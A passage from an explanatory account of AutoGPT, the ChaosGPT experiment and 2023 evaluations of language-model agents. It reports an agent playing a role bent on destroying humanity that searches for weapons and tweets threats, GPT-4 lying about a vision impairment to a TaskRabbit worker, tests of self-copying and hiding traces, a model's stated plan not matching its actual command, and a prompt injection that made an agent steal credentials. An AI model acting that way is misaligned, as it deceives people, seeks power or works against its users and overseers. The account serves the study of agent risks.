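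The model could also start sub-agents. The command to start one took a name, a short task description and a prompt, and the scaffold then opened a separate conversation with a model, usually the cheaper GPT-3.5. Other commands let the main model send a sub-agent further messages, list the sub-agents or delete them. According to the early prompt, the text a sub-agent generated would come back to the main model. Because a sub-agent's conversation did not fill the main context window, the main model could hand over a self-contained job, such as summarizing a long text. Xiao considered the feature promising but undeveloped, and suggested letting sub-agents work at the same time and communicate with one another.

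### Approval and continuous mode

By default, AutoGPT stopped before every command and showed the user the model's thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism, followed by the command and its arguments. The user could type "y" to approve the command, "y -N" to approve N commands in advance, or "n" to end the program. The user could also type feedback, which went to the model.

Xiao reproduced one such screen from VueGPT, an agent meant to build websites with the programming framework Vue. Its primary goal was to build a to-do list application. The model proposed searching for the latest version of Vue first, gave a sensible reason, and wrote "None" under criticism. A user would understandably press "y", but fifty such decisions would become a chore.

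Continuous mode ran commands without stopping for the user's approval. Latent Space described a limited version, which ran for a set number of steps, and an unlimited one, and said both were "very likely to go wrong" and needed close monitoring. A user who has to watch every step closely saves little work by not having to approve it. The mode made most sense for jobs in which a mistake would do little harm.

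Even with approval switched on, users could not always see everything they were approving. The screen showed a web search in full, but the command to run a Python program contained only a file name. The code had appeared some steps earlier, when the model wrote the file, so a user who had skimmed that step was approving a program they had not read. Any agent that reads web pages can also encounter text written to hijack it, a risk known as prompt injection.

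The prompt also misrepresented the user's role. It listed "No user assistance" as a constraint, although by default a user was there at every step and could answer questions. This constraint probably kept the model from stopping to ask for help, which would have defeated the purpose of continuous mode. But it also left the model with no encouragement to ask what an unclear goal meant.

### Nine commands to make a small table

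LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times* records a complete run of its own version of AutoGPT, which used GPT-4 and kept the reply format but offered only a handful of tools. No one approved the steps. The task was to find the winning Boston Marathon times for the five years ending in 2022 and put them in a table with the year, name, country of origin and time.

| Step | Command | What happened |
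|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web search | Searched for the winning times |
| 2 | Web search | Searched for a site with the winning times, although the plan was to read a web page |
| 3 | Read web page | Put the question to Wikipedia's list of winners |
| 4 | Write file | Saved four winners, with no row for 2020 |
| 5 | Write file | Saved the same four rows under another name |
| 6 | Write file | Saved them under a third name, with full country names and a row for the canceled 2020 race |
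| 7 | Process file | Displayed the third file as a table |
| 8 | Process file | Displayed the same file with the same instruction |
| 9 | Finish | Announced that the table was ready |

The run mostly succeeded. The names and times in the third file are correct for the men's race. The table leaves out the women's winners, though the request did not exclude them, and none of the model's replies mention the omission.

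A person who knew where to look would have needed about three of these commands: one to read the page, one to write the table and one to finish. Searching for the page would have added a fourth. The fifth and eighth steps added nothing, but the sixth improved on the fourth, because the request was for five years and the first two files covered only four years.

In steps 5 and 6, the model wrote that it had found the times and now needed to generate a table, as though the earlier files did not exist. The plan ended with "Complete the task" at step 5 but went back to creating a table at step 6, in wording close to that of the first three steps. A list with finished items crossed off would have made the duplication obvious, but the only list was the one the model rewrote each time.

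The plan in four of the first six steps also included "Ensure there are no legal complications". Nothing about marathon times calls for this, so the model was probably repeating fixed text from the prompt. This did no harm here, but it shows how a general instruction could enter the plan for a task it did not apply to.

At step 2, the model's command did not match its plan. The model wrote that the search had not produced the specific information it needed and that it "must switch" to reading a web page. Its reasoning, plan and summary for the user all named the page-reading tool, but the command was another web search.

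The search may have been the better choice, because the model needed an address before it could read a page, and searching for a suitable site was a reasonable way to get one. Still, a user who relied on the summary would have expected the program to open a page, so anyone supervising the program has reason to be wary of the written thoughts. The mismatch hardly matters for a search, but the scaffold would have treated it the same way if the command had been to delete a file.

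The self-criticism field contributed little in this run. The model wrote "None" in seven of the nine replies and repeated the same sentence in the other two, about the difficulty of finding the right web page. That sentence doesn't mention the run's most visible faults, the repeated files and the repeated display. One run isn't enough to conclude that the field was useless in general.

At the last step, the program returned a sentence saying it had generated the table, but did not include the table. It had appeared on the screen at steps 7 and 8 and was in one of three similarly named files, two of which were incomplete. A user who read only the final message would have had to find out which file to open.

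The program called a model more often than the count of nine commands suggests. The page-reading tool cut the page into pieces of 500 characters and sent them to the model four at a time, then made one more request to combine the answers. A page of 40,000 characters would need more than 20 requests. LangChain had chosen very small pieces for demonstration, so a practical version would need fewer requests. The tool for displaying the file was also an agent, with its own loop of thoughts and actions and a limit of 30 rounds. The first time it displayed the file, it printed the table correctly. It then wrote that it had used the wrong tool, and it copied the table out again as its answer.

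### The cost of fifty steps

Xiao used GPT-4's launch prices to estimate the cost of an AutoGPT run, on the assumption that every step filled an 8,000-token window, with 80% of it prompt and 20% reply. Each step then cost

6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.288,

and 50 steps, which Xiao considered a common average for a small task, cost $14.40.

The replies in this estimate are too long. Those in the marathon run are mostly a few hundred tokens, not 1,600. The prompt also takes some time to fill up. Suppose instead that the system message and memories take 2,000 tokens, that each step adds 500 to the history, and that the scaffold keeps the prompt below 7,000. With replies of 300 tokens, the totals come out as follows:

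| Assumption | Prompt tokens over 50 steps | Reply tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full window at every step (Xiao) | 320,000 | 80,000 | $14.40 |
| History grows until the prompt reaches 7,000 tokens | 322,500 | 15,000 | $10.58 |
| No history in the prompt, only rules and memories | 100,000 | 15,000 | $3.90 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. It puts the cost of a 50-step run at about $10, excluding any requests from sub-agents or tools. By the same estimate, the nine steps of the marathon run cost about $1.24, excluding the requests inside its tools. Most of the money went on resending old text. In the middle row, the replies cost 90 cents and the prompts cost the rest.

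The few reports from users agree with this. Analytics India Magazine quoted a disappointed commenter on the forum Hacker News who said that the program had "wasted $10 of API access". Users paid for every step, whether or not it achieved anything. Xiao mentioned users whose agents had been stuck in a loop all night. At ten seconds per request, an agent could take up to 2,880 steps in eight hours, which would cost about $830 at Xiao's rate. A real run would take fewer steps because commands also take time, but the bill could still be large. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental charges of this kind were the most immediate risk of such programs.

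Xiao also objected that AutoGPT had no way to turn the successful steps of a task into a reusable procedure, a problem that lower prices would not fix. Suppose someone pays $14.40 for an agent to work out how to find a Christmas recipe, and then wants one for Thanksgiving. Although only the name of the festival has changed, AutoGPT would have to start again, at the same price and with the same chance of getting lost.

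### From open-ended agent to saved workflows

In *Performance*, a note on the project's GitHub page dated 10 September 2023, Auto-GPT's developers explained what makes a general-purpose agent succeed or fail. They wrote that an agent has to understand its task and may turn it into a plan or to-do list. They considered it "paramount" that the agent then stick to the task and not alter or expand it without involving the user.

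That requirement applied "during setup" as well as during the run. It is hard to reconcile with the earlier idea of an agent that works out for itself what to do. GPT-4 had already expanded the task when it turned one sentence about vegan chocolate into five goals, and it could do so again with each new plan. Under the note, the agent's job is to find steps toward the user's goal, but it needs the user's consent to change what the goal includes.

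The developers also wrote that agents often fail to notice when an action has not had the intended result and continue as if it had worked, which can lead to made-up information. Part of the remedy was for a failing tool to return an error message clear enough for the model to understand the problem and deal with it. This is more specific than asking the model to criticize itself constantly, because it puts evidence of the failure into the next prompt.

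In the note, the developers recommended keeping prompts focused. They warned that unnecessary complexity could make an agent perform worse and that changing a single word could have unpredictable effects. The same prompt could also produce different replies, so they argued for judging any change by its average success rate over repeated trials. As a rule of thumb, they said that if an agent passes a test between 30% and 80% of the time, minor changes to the prompt will probably raise that to more than 95%. They gave no data for this, and it sounds optimistic given their warning about single-word changes.

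The developers wrote in the note that a memory system uses more tokens and may help only in long runs, so in many cases it would not be worth the extra tokens. During 2023 they removed support for Pinecone and the other external vector databases. In April, Xiao had criticized the databases for being faster than such small collections required. The developers went further, questioning whether a typical run needed a memory system at all.

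According to AI Engineer, a company formed around AutoGPT in 2023, hired most of its maintainers, and received a reported $12 million in funding that year. The venture capital firm Redpoint confirms on its *AutoGPT* page that it took part in the seed round.

On 20 September 2024, AutoGPT's developers moved the original agent into a folder named "classic". Four days later, Richards announced its successor in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform* (2024). The successor was a different kind of program, and it became the company's main product. According to notes added that November, the original AutoGPT was an experiment that had "concluded its initial research phase", and it has known security vulnerabilities that no one will fix.

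On the new platform, users could build an agent by connecting blocks into a workflow. One block might fetch data from an outside service, another might send text to a language model, and another might choose between two branches depending on the result. The model still wrote text and made judgments inside individual blocks, but the workflow determined which block ran next. The original program had depended on the model choosing any command from the full list, and the new design removed that step. Users could also run a saved workflow again with a different festival, which addressed Xiao's complaint about recipes.

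A workflow is less flexible because it can handle only the situations its builder has provided for, and someone has to build it. The company has since handed part of that work back to a model through AutoPilot, an assistant that turns a plain-English request into an agent. According to AutoGPT's *Smarter Automation, Fresher Design, Open for Business* (2026), an update covering May and June 2026, AutoPilot first breaks the request into steps so that the user can review the approach. After finishing a complex procedure, it can also save it as a reusable recipe. The same update opened paid plans to everyone and ended the waiting list.

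The company has now moved further toward a conversational interface. AutoGPT's website offers 33 "Experts", agents with roles such as writing articles or finding sales prospects, and an agent named Otto that coordinates them. A customer describes a job to Otto, which passes it to the right Expert, and can schedule recurring jobs. The standard plan costs $50 a month, with workflow runs charged separately. The visual builder is still available for those who want to define the steps themselves, and anyone with a suitable computer can run the platform and pay only for the models.

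Customers choose which accounts each Expert can use and set a spending threshold above which it needs their approval. In 2023, AutoGPT required the user's approval before every command by default, and the alternative was to turn approval off entirely.

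## ChaosGPT and the public alarm

ChaosGPT was a run of AutoGPT in which an anonymous user told the program to destroy humanity and switched on continuous mode, so it never stopped for approval. The user posted a video of the run on YouTube on 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT's release. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet trends, gives the title as "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". Almost everything known about the experiment comes from what the user chose to publish in this video, a sequel and a Twitter account.

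### Five goals and a search for weapons

The video opened with the words "Continuous mode: Enabled" and a standard warning that also appears in AutoGPT's user guide. According to the warning, the mode is "potentially dangerous" and the program may "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

The settings came next. The user had named the agent ChaosGPT and given it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. AutoGPT had room for five goals, and the user filled all of them. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity* (2023) listed them with the explanation attached to each:

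| Goal | Explanation, in brief |
|---|---|
| Destroy humanity | The AI sees humanity as a threat to its own survival and to the planet |
| Establish global dominance | It aims for as much power and as many resources as possible |
| Cause chaos and destruction | It enjoys chaos, as amusement or as an experiment |
| Control humanity through manipulation | It plans to control people's emotions through social media and other channels |
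| Attain immortality | It seeks to keep existing, copy itself and evolve |

The user may have written these explanations or had a chatbot draft them. Either way, they were in place before the model chose its first command.

The model began by writing that it should find the most destructive weapons available to humans, so that it could plan how to use them. It searched Google for "most destructive weapons", and a news article led it to the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that it then decided to tweet about the bomb "to attract followers who are interested in destructive weapons".

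Later in the video, the model started a GPT-3.5 sub-agent to research deadly weapons. The sub-agent declined, replying that it was focused only on peace. The main model tried and failed to persuade it, then went back to searching Google itself.

The Decoder reported that the main model was also GPT-3.5, while a user on OpenAI's developer forum thought it was mostly GPT-4. If The Decoder was right, two copies of the same model responded in opposite ways to much the same subject, most likely because their prompts differed. The main model's prompt gave it a villain's role and five goals, while the sub-agent started with a fresh conversation.

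The model also wrote that it would need more power before it could have a weapon like the Tsar Bomba, and that manipulating people was the most sensible way to get that power. The Decoder noted that the model planned to do this within the law. The goal of destroying humanity gave it no obvious reason to obey the law, so this restriction probably came from AutoGPT's standard instructions, like the legal step in the plan for the marathon table.

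The first tweet called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever created and raised the question of what would happen "if I got my hands on one". The second described humans as among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence and stated a commitment to eliminating them. When Vice first reported on the experiment, the account had 19 followers, and the two tweets were the experiment's only effect on the outside world.

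### Coverage and a second video

The story reached a much larger audience. Vice and the gaming site Dexerto covered it on 7 April, according to Know Your Meme, which counted more than 119,000 views of the video in its first week. On 11 April, BGR's *AI bot tweets out plan to ‘eliminate’ humanity* (2023) described the bot's aim as saving the Earth. IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* opened with mock regret at having to tell readers this. In the Indian business press, Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT* described the video as showing a chatbot's manifesto.

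Some of these reports would have misled readers about what had happened. BGR and Outlook Business both attributed AutoGPT to OpenAI, which had only supplied the model. BGR also wrote that continuous mode had triggered the tweet, but AutoGPT could tweet without that mode, and the hostile content came from the goals it had been given.

A second video, "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message", followed within days. In it, the model wrote that destroying humanity might require power and resources "which I currently do not have", and proposed starting with the more achievable goal of controlling people through manipulation. According to Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*, the plan was to read the comments on earlier tweets, reply with a message that encouraged supporters, and then research manipulation techniques.

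ChaosGPT's plan required it to conceal its intentions, but its Twitter account posted that "the masses are easily swayed", with hashtags for domination and control, while its user was publishing the model's reasoning on YouTube. The account told one Twitter user that humanity was doomed and promised another a reward under its rule. According to Know Your Meme, it tried to recruit internet personalities on 9 April.

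By Vice's second report, the account had about 2,600 followers. Most of them probably came because of the news coverage, since the tweets had reached almost nobody before it. Vice reported fewer than 100 likes per tweet. Know Your Meme gave higher figures for the first two tweets, more than 160 and more than 400 likes within a week, but even these are small for a story reported on several continents.

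Twitter then banned the account. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum titled *ChaosGPT*, one user was only half surprised by the ban but thought it should have been obvious that the project was a joke. Another pointed out that anyone could run the same program on a laptop, and that it would stop when the laptop was turned off.

OpenAI could also have stopped the run by withdrawing the user's access to its API. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster* thought this made agents built on a company's API safer than agents built on models that people can download and run themselves.

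### What the user supplied and what the model added

Much of what the coverage presented as the program's own thinking came from the user. The wish to save the planet, which BGR put in its headline, and the tweet about destructive and selfish humans both restate the explanation attached to the first goal. The fourth goal named social media as the means of control from the beginning, although Vice described the move to Twitter as a change of strategy. Tweeting was also the most direct way for AutoGPT to reach the public.

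The user supplied the role and the goals, and let the agent act on them without approval. The scaffold supplied the commands and the reply format. That format produced the running commentary that made the video so unsettling, and it would have produced similar commentary for a harmless task such as finding a recipe.

The model contributed less. It responded to "destroy humanity" by looking up weapons, picked the largest bomb it found, wrote the tweets and ranked the goals by difficulty. It gave a reason for each step, but the reasons did not form a workable plan. The reports do not show the program getting any closer to obtaining a weapon, and followers interested in bombs would not have helped it get one.

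Inquirer Technology concluded that the machine was "merely following its user's commands". The user did set the goals, but did not tell the program to start a sub-agent or argue with it. When an agent works out the steps itself, someone can order a harmful result without knowing how to bring it about. In this case, the steps the model worked out were harmless.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It cites ChaosGPT as an example of power-seeking behavior for "exogenous reasons", meaning that the behavior came from the user's instructions rather than from the system itself. The run is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model would seek power without such instructions. It is better evidence that a model of that period could accept a destructive role and keep to it for many steps, even though OpenAI had trained its models to refuse harmful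 requests.

### The pause letter and the article in TIME

ChaosGPT appeared when warnings about AI were already in the news. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check.

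The letter's web page is dated 22 March, but press attention came a week later. By then the letter had 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Business Insider. The page now shows 31,810.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME dated 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none but that the letter understated the danger. He predicted that "everyone will die" if development went ahead, and ended by demanding to "shut it all down". He wanted governments to be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

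Richards released AutoGPT the next day, and ChaosGPT followed within a week. People who had just read that AI might kill everyone could now watch a video of a program writing about how to do it. But the two warnings and the video were about different dangers. Yudkowsky was worried about AI that became smarter than people, whatever goal its makers had in mind. ChaosGPT was much less capable than a person, and a person had given it its destructive goal. Vice drew the same contrast between ChaosGPT and the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is harmless in itself.

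The proposed pause would not have affected ChaosGPT either. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute said the letter did not call for a ban on using systems already on the market. ChaosGPT's user needed only one such system and AutoGPT's free code. A six-month limit on training larger models could have delayed a more capable ChaosGPT, but it would not have stopped programs that turned existing models into agents.

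On OpenAI's forum, one participant wanted ChaosGPT shut down immediately in case it hacked into a country's nuclear weapons. This person had not supported the six-month delay before but wrote that the experiment "changed my mind". When another user replied that GPT-4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, the first participant asked what would happen when a later model was better. Another reply pointed out that most critical systems had passwords, but this did not settle the question about later models.

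### Was it a joke?

Most of the forum's participants found ChaosGPT funny. They compared it to Professor Chaos, a cartoon villain from South Park, and suspected that its author wanted clicks. One argued that its style came from its training data, because real criminals seldom try to take over the world, so most text about doing so concerns villains in films and cartoons, and a model trained on that text will continue the story in the same way. Vice similarly called the program's output an echo of science fiction and social media posts written by people.

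If ChaosGPT was a joke, that would explain well its name, theatrical goals and hashtags, and the decision to publish everything. But whether it was a joke has little bearing on the risk, because AutoGPT could not distinguish a joke from a serious order and sent the model the same words in either case. If the program had been capable of serious damage, it could have caused it even if the user was joking.

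Vice saw the experiment mainly as a demonstration of how limited such programs were. It showed that a publicly available AI program could write text, search Google and tweet. Someone had posted the video on AutoGPT's chat server with the comment "This is not funny", but Vice's reporter thought it was, at least for the time being.

In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz called AutoGPT harmless "for now" but argued that ChaosGPT had partly answered the old question of why an AI would ever want to destroy humanity. The answer was that "humans are going to tell it to do that". He argued that however stupid an instruction might seem, somebody would try it early on and deliberately make it worse.

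The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* made the same argument in terms of numbers. A tweet was the worst that ChaosGPT could manage, but if an AI capable of severe harm became available, it would take only one person to ask for that harm. Suppose that each of *N* users gives such an order with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

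1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

AutoGPT collected about 44,000 GitHub stars in a week. If that many people had tried it, and one in 10,000 was inclined to give it such a goal, the chance of at least one attempt would have been about 99%. These figures are illustrative, since people can star a project without running it and nobody has measured how many would be so inclined, but they show why an attempt within six days should not have been a surprise.

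A person who would type "destroy humanity" into AutoGPT for a laugh might not type it into a program that could do it, so *p* should fall as the danger grows. If *p* is one in a million, the chance that at least one of 44,000 users gives the order is only about 4%, but among ten million users it is again close to certain.

Some people would also give an agent a destructive goal in earnest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. Such groups are rare, but the argument holds even if there are only a few.

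The argument establishes that someone will give the order, but whether harm follows depends on whether the model complies, what the scaffold allows it to do, and whether anyone notices in time. ChaosGPT's sub-agent refused even to research weapons, and Twitter closed the account. Neither barrier mattered much when the main model was so weak, but such barriers would matter if it were stronger.

Mowshowitz also worried that a well-meant goal, such as ending world hunger or stopping climate change, could lead a very capable agent to take control of the world if that were the most reliable way to achieve it. ChaosGPT provides no evidence for this concern, since its user asked for destruction outright. BabyAGI received the goal of solving world hunger that spring and produced lists of research tasks.

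*Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, another LessWrong post from April 2023, took a more alarmed tone and called the situation "bone-chilling". It said that ChaosGPT was too stupid to get very far but would improve with every new model and better scaffold. Its author reported feeling "visceral fear" of AI for the first time after reading the program's thoughts, and predicted that watching agents think would change public opinion. A commenter on *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster* thought the experiment could be a "huge win for public concern" because the model was still too weak to succeed.

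Commenting later on the first of these posts, its author wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than expected. The author added that agents built on language models have an advantage because their developers train them to follow instructions as intended. This training helps when an agent might otherwise take a well-meant goal too literally, but not when the user intends harm, unless the model also refuses some instructions.

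### How safety researchers retold the run

Two months after the video, Hendrycks and two colleagues used ChaosGPT to introduce the risk that people would deliberately release rogue AI agents. They called it "merely a warning" because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread, but they thought it offered a glimpse of what more advanced agents might do. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, so their paper and the newsletter represent one organization's view.

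Their conclusion is fair, but parts of their description make the run sound more impressive than it was. They wrote that the project had "bypassed the AI's safety filters". According to the press reports, the project only gave the main model a villainous role and a set of goals through OpenAI's ordinary API, and the model went along with the role. The phrase is defensible if it means that the prompt avoided a refusal, but the one refusal in the reports came from the sub-agent, and the main model did not overcome it. The "research on nuclear weapons" they mention consisted, according to Vice, of web searches about a famous bomb.

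*Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of safety risks that cites their paper in the same paragraph, goes further. It states that ChaosGPT "circumvented AI's safety barriers" and tried to communicate with other AIs in order to harm humanity. Vice reported that the other AI was a sub-agent that ChaosGPT had started itself to look things up. A reader who knew only the survey could think the program had contacted independent systems to organize an attack.

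*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* stays closer to the reports, mentioning the searches and the saved results and allowing that the experiment was "perhaps intended as a joke". It includes the case because the line between an accident and malicious use had blurred. Someone who gives an agent a destructive goal for fun does not expect it to succeed, so any damage would be partly an accident, even though the order was deliberate.

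By 2026, researchers could illustrate misuse with less theatrical examples than ChaosGPT. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies offensive cyber operations as the chief current concern about people who deploy agents for harmful purposes. It also discusses hijacking an agent that belongs to someone else, which ChaosGPT's user had no need to do. In one case, instructions that attackers hid in a website caused Google's Antigravity agent to steal credentials and code from its user, who had not asked for anything harmful.

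## How the 2023 agents did in controlled tests

Nobody scored ChaosGPT, but researchers had already examined a related risk more carefully. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, which tested whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves without human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report released with the model, describes the result.

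### The autonomy test before GPT-4's release

ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it reason in writing, run code and delegate work to copies of itself. AutoGPT later offered much the same abilities. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, with a rented server, a little money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The test tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the current one.

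OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at this. The system card gives no scores, number of trials or comparison with people, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to succeeding. ARC also had no access to the final model, which had a longer context window, and could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own further training before anyone could reliably judge the released version.

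In a famous episode, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a later account by the team that ran the test, shows how much help the model had. The idea of hiring someone came from the prompt, which also supplied a false name and a debit card. A researcher acted as the web browser, carrying out the model's commands by hand, including some that were unclear. When a second CAPTCHA blocked the login page, the model proposed handing it to another copy of itself, which could not have seen the image either. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the TaskRabbit worker could solve it.

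The model came up with the excuse about eyesight itself, but the run still failed. The model gave the worker five stars and a 10% tip before it went back to enter the last answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had timed out.

ARC Evals allowed this kind of help because it was looking for abilities just beyond the reach of current models. GPT-4 fell short even with a person helping, which makes the negative verdict more convincing. The help also makes the TaskRabbit conversation poor evidence of what the loop could do alone.

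### AutoGPT on a shopping site and in a simulated household

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, June 2023) reported scores for Auto-GPT on WebShop, a mock shopping site, and ALFWorld, a set of household text games, both used in the ReAct paper. On WebShop, an agent receives a request, such as one for a folding storage box in faux leather measuring 60 by 40 by 40 centimetres, and succeeds only if it buys an item that matches on every point, including the price.

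The researchers gave AutoGPT each request as its goal and each possible action as a tool. They ran the first 50 WebShop requests and 134 ALFWorld games with four models. They also tried adding advice to the prompt at each step, instructing the language model to use it as a reference and make its own judgment. The advice came from small models that other researchers had trained to imitate expert behavior on these tasks.

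| Percentage of tasks solved | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0 | 48.5 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 and advice | 30.0 | 51.5 |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0 | 8.2 |
| AutoGPT with Claude and advice | 24.0 | 9.0 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 and advice | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0 | 0 |
| Small trained model alone | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| Buying the first search result | 6.0 | – |

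The agents' performance depended heavily on the model. In ALFWorld, where agents do household chores in a game, GPT-4 solved over six times as many games as GPT-3.5 in the same scaffold. Vicuna, an open-source model, scored zero on WebShop because it could not produce replies in the format the scaffold required.

The WebShop differences are harder to interpret. With *n* tasks and a success rate *p*, the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move the result, is

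√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

GPT-4's 24% score on 50 requests has a standard error of about six percentage points, so its 1.3-point lead over the small trained model could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran AutoGPT without advice only once because a low-randomness setting made repeated runs nearly identical, but that setting doesn't remove the chance variation from which requests happened to be the first 50. The ALFWorld gap between GPT-4 and the trained model, 18 points on 134 games, is too large to attribute to that kind of variation.

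AutoGPT was also allowed fewer steps than the trained model, 20 rather than 100 on WebShop and 35 rather than 50 in ALFWorld. Partly for this reason, GPT-4 made a purchase in only 68% of its WebShop runs. When it did buy something, it chose the right item 35% of the time, compared with 23% for the trained model, which always bought something. The researchers pointed out that a real shopper might prefer an agent that buys nothing to one that buys the wrong thing.

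The advice helped all three working models on WebShop. Claude and GPT-3.5 mostly followed the adviser's suggestions and, as one would expect, rose to about its level. GPT-4 disagreed with its adviser more often and scored higher than it did, reaching 32% when given five suggestions instead of one. Random advice halved GPT-3.5's score to 6%. In ALFWorld, GPT-4 gained only four games with advice, and GPT-3.5 did worse with it than without. These results do not establish that advice helps agents in general.

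The study had no human baseline, but the human experts in the ReAct paper succeeded on WebShop more than twice as often as AutoGPT with GPT-4. The older PaLM model, using ReAct, also did better in both settings than GPT-4 did with AutoGPT. This comparison is rough because the step limits and samples differed. The prompts differed too. ReAct's contained complete worked examples of similar tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues gave AutoGPT only one to three examples of how to use its tools, and found that it performed poorly without them.

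The shopping and household tasks can't show whether a loop beats a single prompt, because a model without a loop can't attempt them. It has to see the search results before it can choose a product, and look in the cupboards before it can find a mug.

### The same model with and without AutoGPT

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *GAIA*, published that November. GAIA is a set of 466 questions for AI assistants, each with one short correct answer that a program can check. The questions are easy to understand but tedious to answer. One asks for the enrollment in a 2018 clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The question's writer took eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90.

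Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions usually need several tools and five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of tools and steps. The researchers tested GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 inside AutoGPT, and GPT-4 in ChatGPT with plugins such as a web browser. They also checked whether the answer could be worked out from the first page of web search results.

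| Percentage correct | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All 466 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 | 0.65 |
| Search engine | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.7 | 6.8 |

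Across all 466 questions, AutoGPT answered about 22 correctly and plain GPT-4 about 20. AutoGPT got roughly eight more right than GPT-4 at Level 1 but five fewer at Level 2, where it answered only one of 245 correctly. A program that can take many steps ought to have had its greatest advantage at Level 2.

Plain GPT-4 could not open a web page or a file. Mialon and colleagues attributed most of its correct answers on web-browsing questions to facts it had memorized in training. AutoGPT had web access, a memory and no limit on its steps, but its gain over plain GPT-4 was too small to distinguish from chance. Switching to the newer GPT-4 Turbo, still without tools, produced a larger gain.

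AutoGPT was also slow. At Level 1, it took 7.6 minutes per question and got one in seven right, or about 53 minutes per correct answer. GPT-4 with plugins took about two minutes per correct answer, and people took about seven. The timings for plain GPT-4 and AutoGPT are approximate because they come from samples of 20 questions, but more careful measurement probably wouldn't close a gap this large.

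The plugin result shows that tools could help GPT-4 considerably. For each question, a researcher chose either up to three plugins or a mode that could run code, depending on what the question seemed to need, whereas AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. The model then searched, read and refined its search by itself, so ChatGPT with plugins was also a kind of loop. Mialon and colleagues treated the plugin score as an estimate of what GPT-4 might do if it could choose tools well, and noted that nobody could reproduce the score exactly because plugins kept changing or disappearing.

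"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" called AutoGPT's results disappointing. It said AutoGPT's prompt and its settings for the GPT-4 API may have been the cause, and that a new evaluation was needed. Craig Swift, a co-author, worked at AutoGPT, so the score is unlikely to be the result of testers being hostile to the agent or unfamiliar with it.

The human score of 92% is slightly inflated because it comes from the people who checked the questions and leaves out questions that proved ambiguous, which the team repaired or removed. The checkers were all based in the United States, and the questions are in English. These limitations matter little given that the best system scored 15%.

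### Twelve tasks with no help

ARC's evaluation team, which became the separate organization METR, also tested its question from March more formally. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from language models and simple scaffolds and gave each the same 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from looking up information on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, and the agents could use a web browser and run commands on a computer.

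This time a person stepped in only when the model refused to do something, not when an agent got stuck. The agents completed 9 of 48 runs (19%), all on the easier tasks. Some of the failed runs ended with the agent repeating itself.

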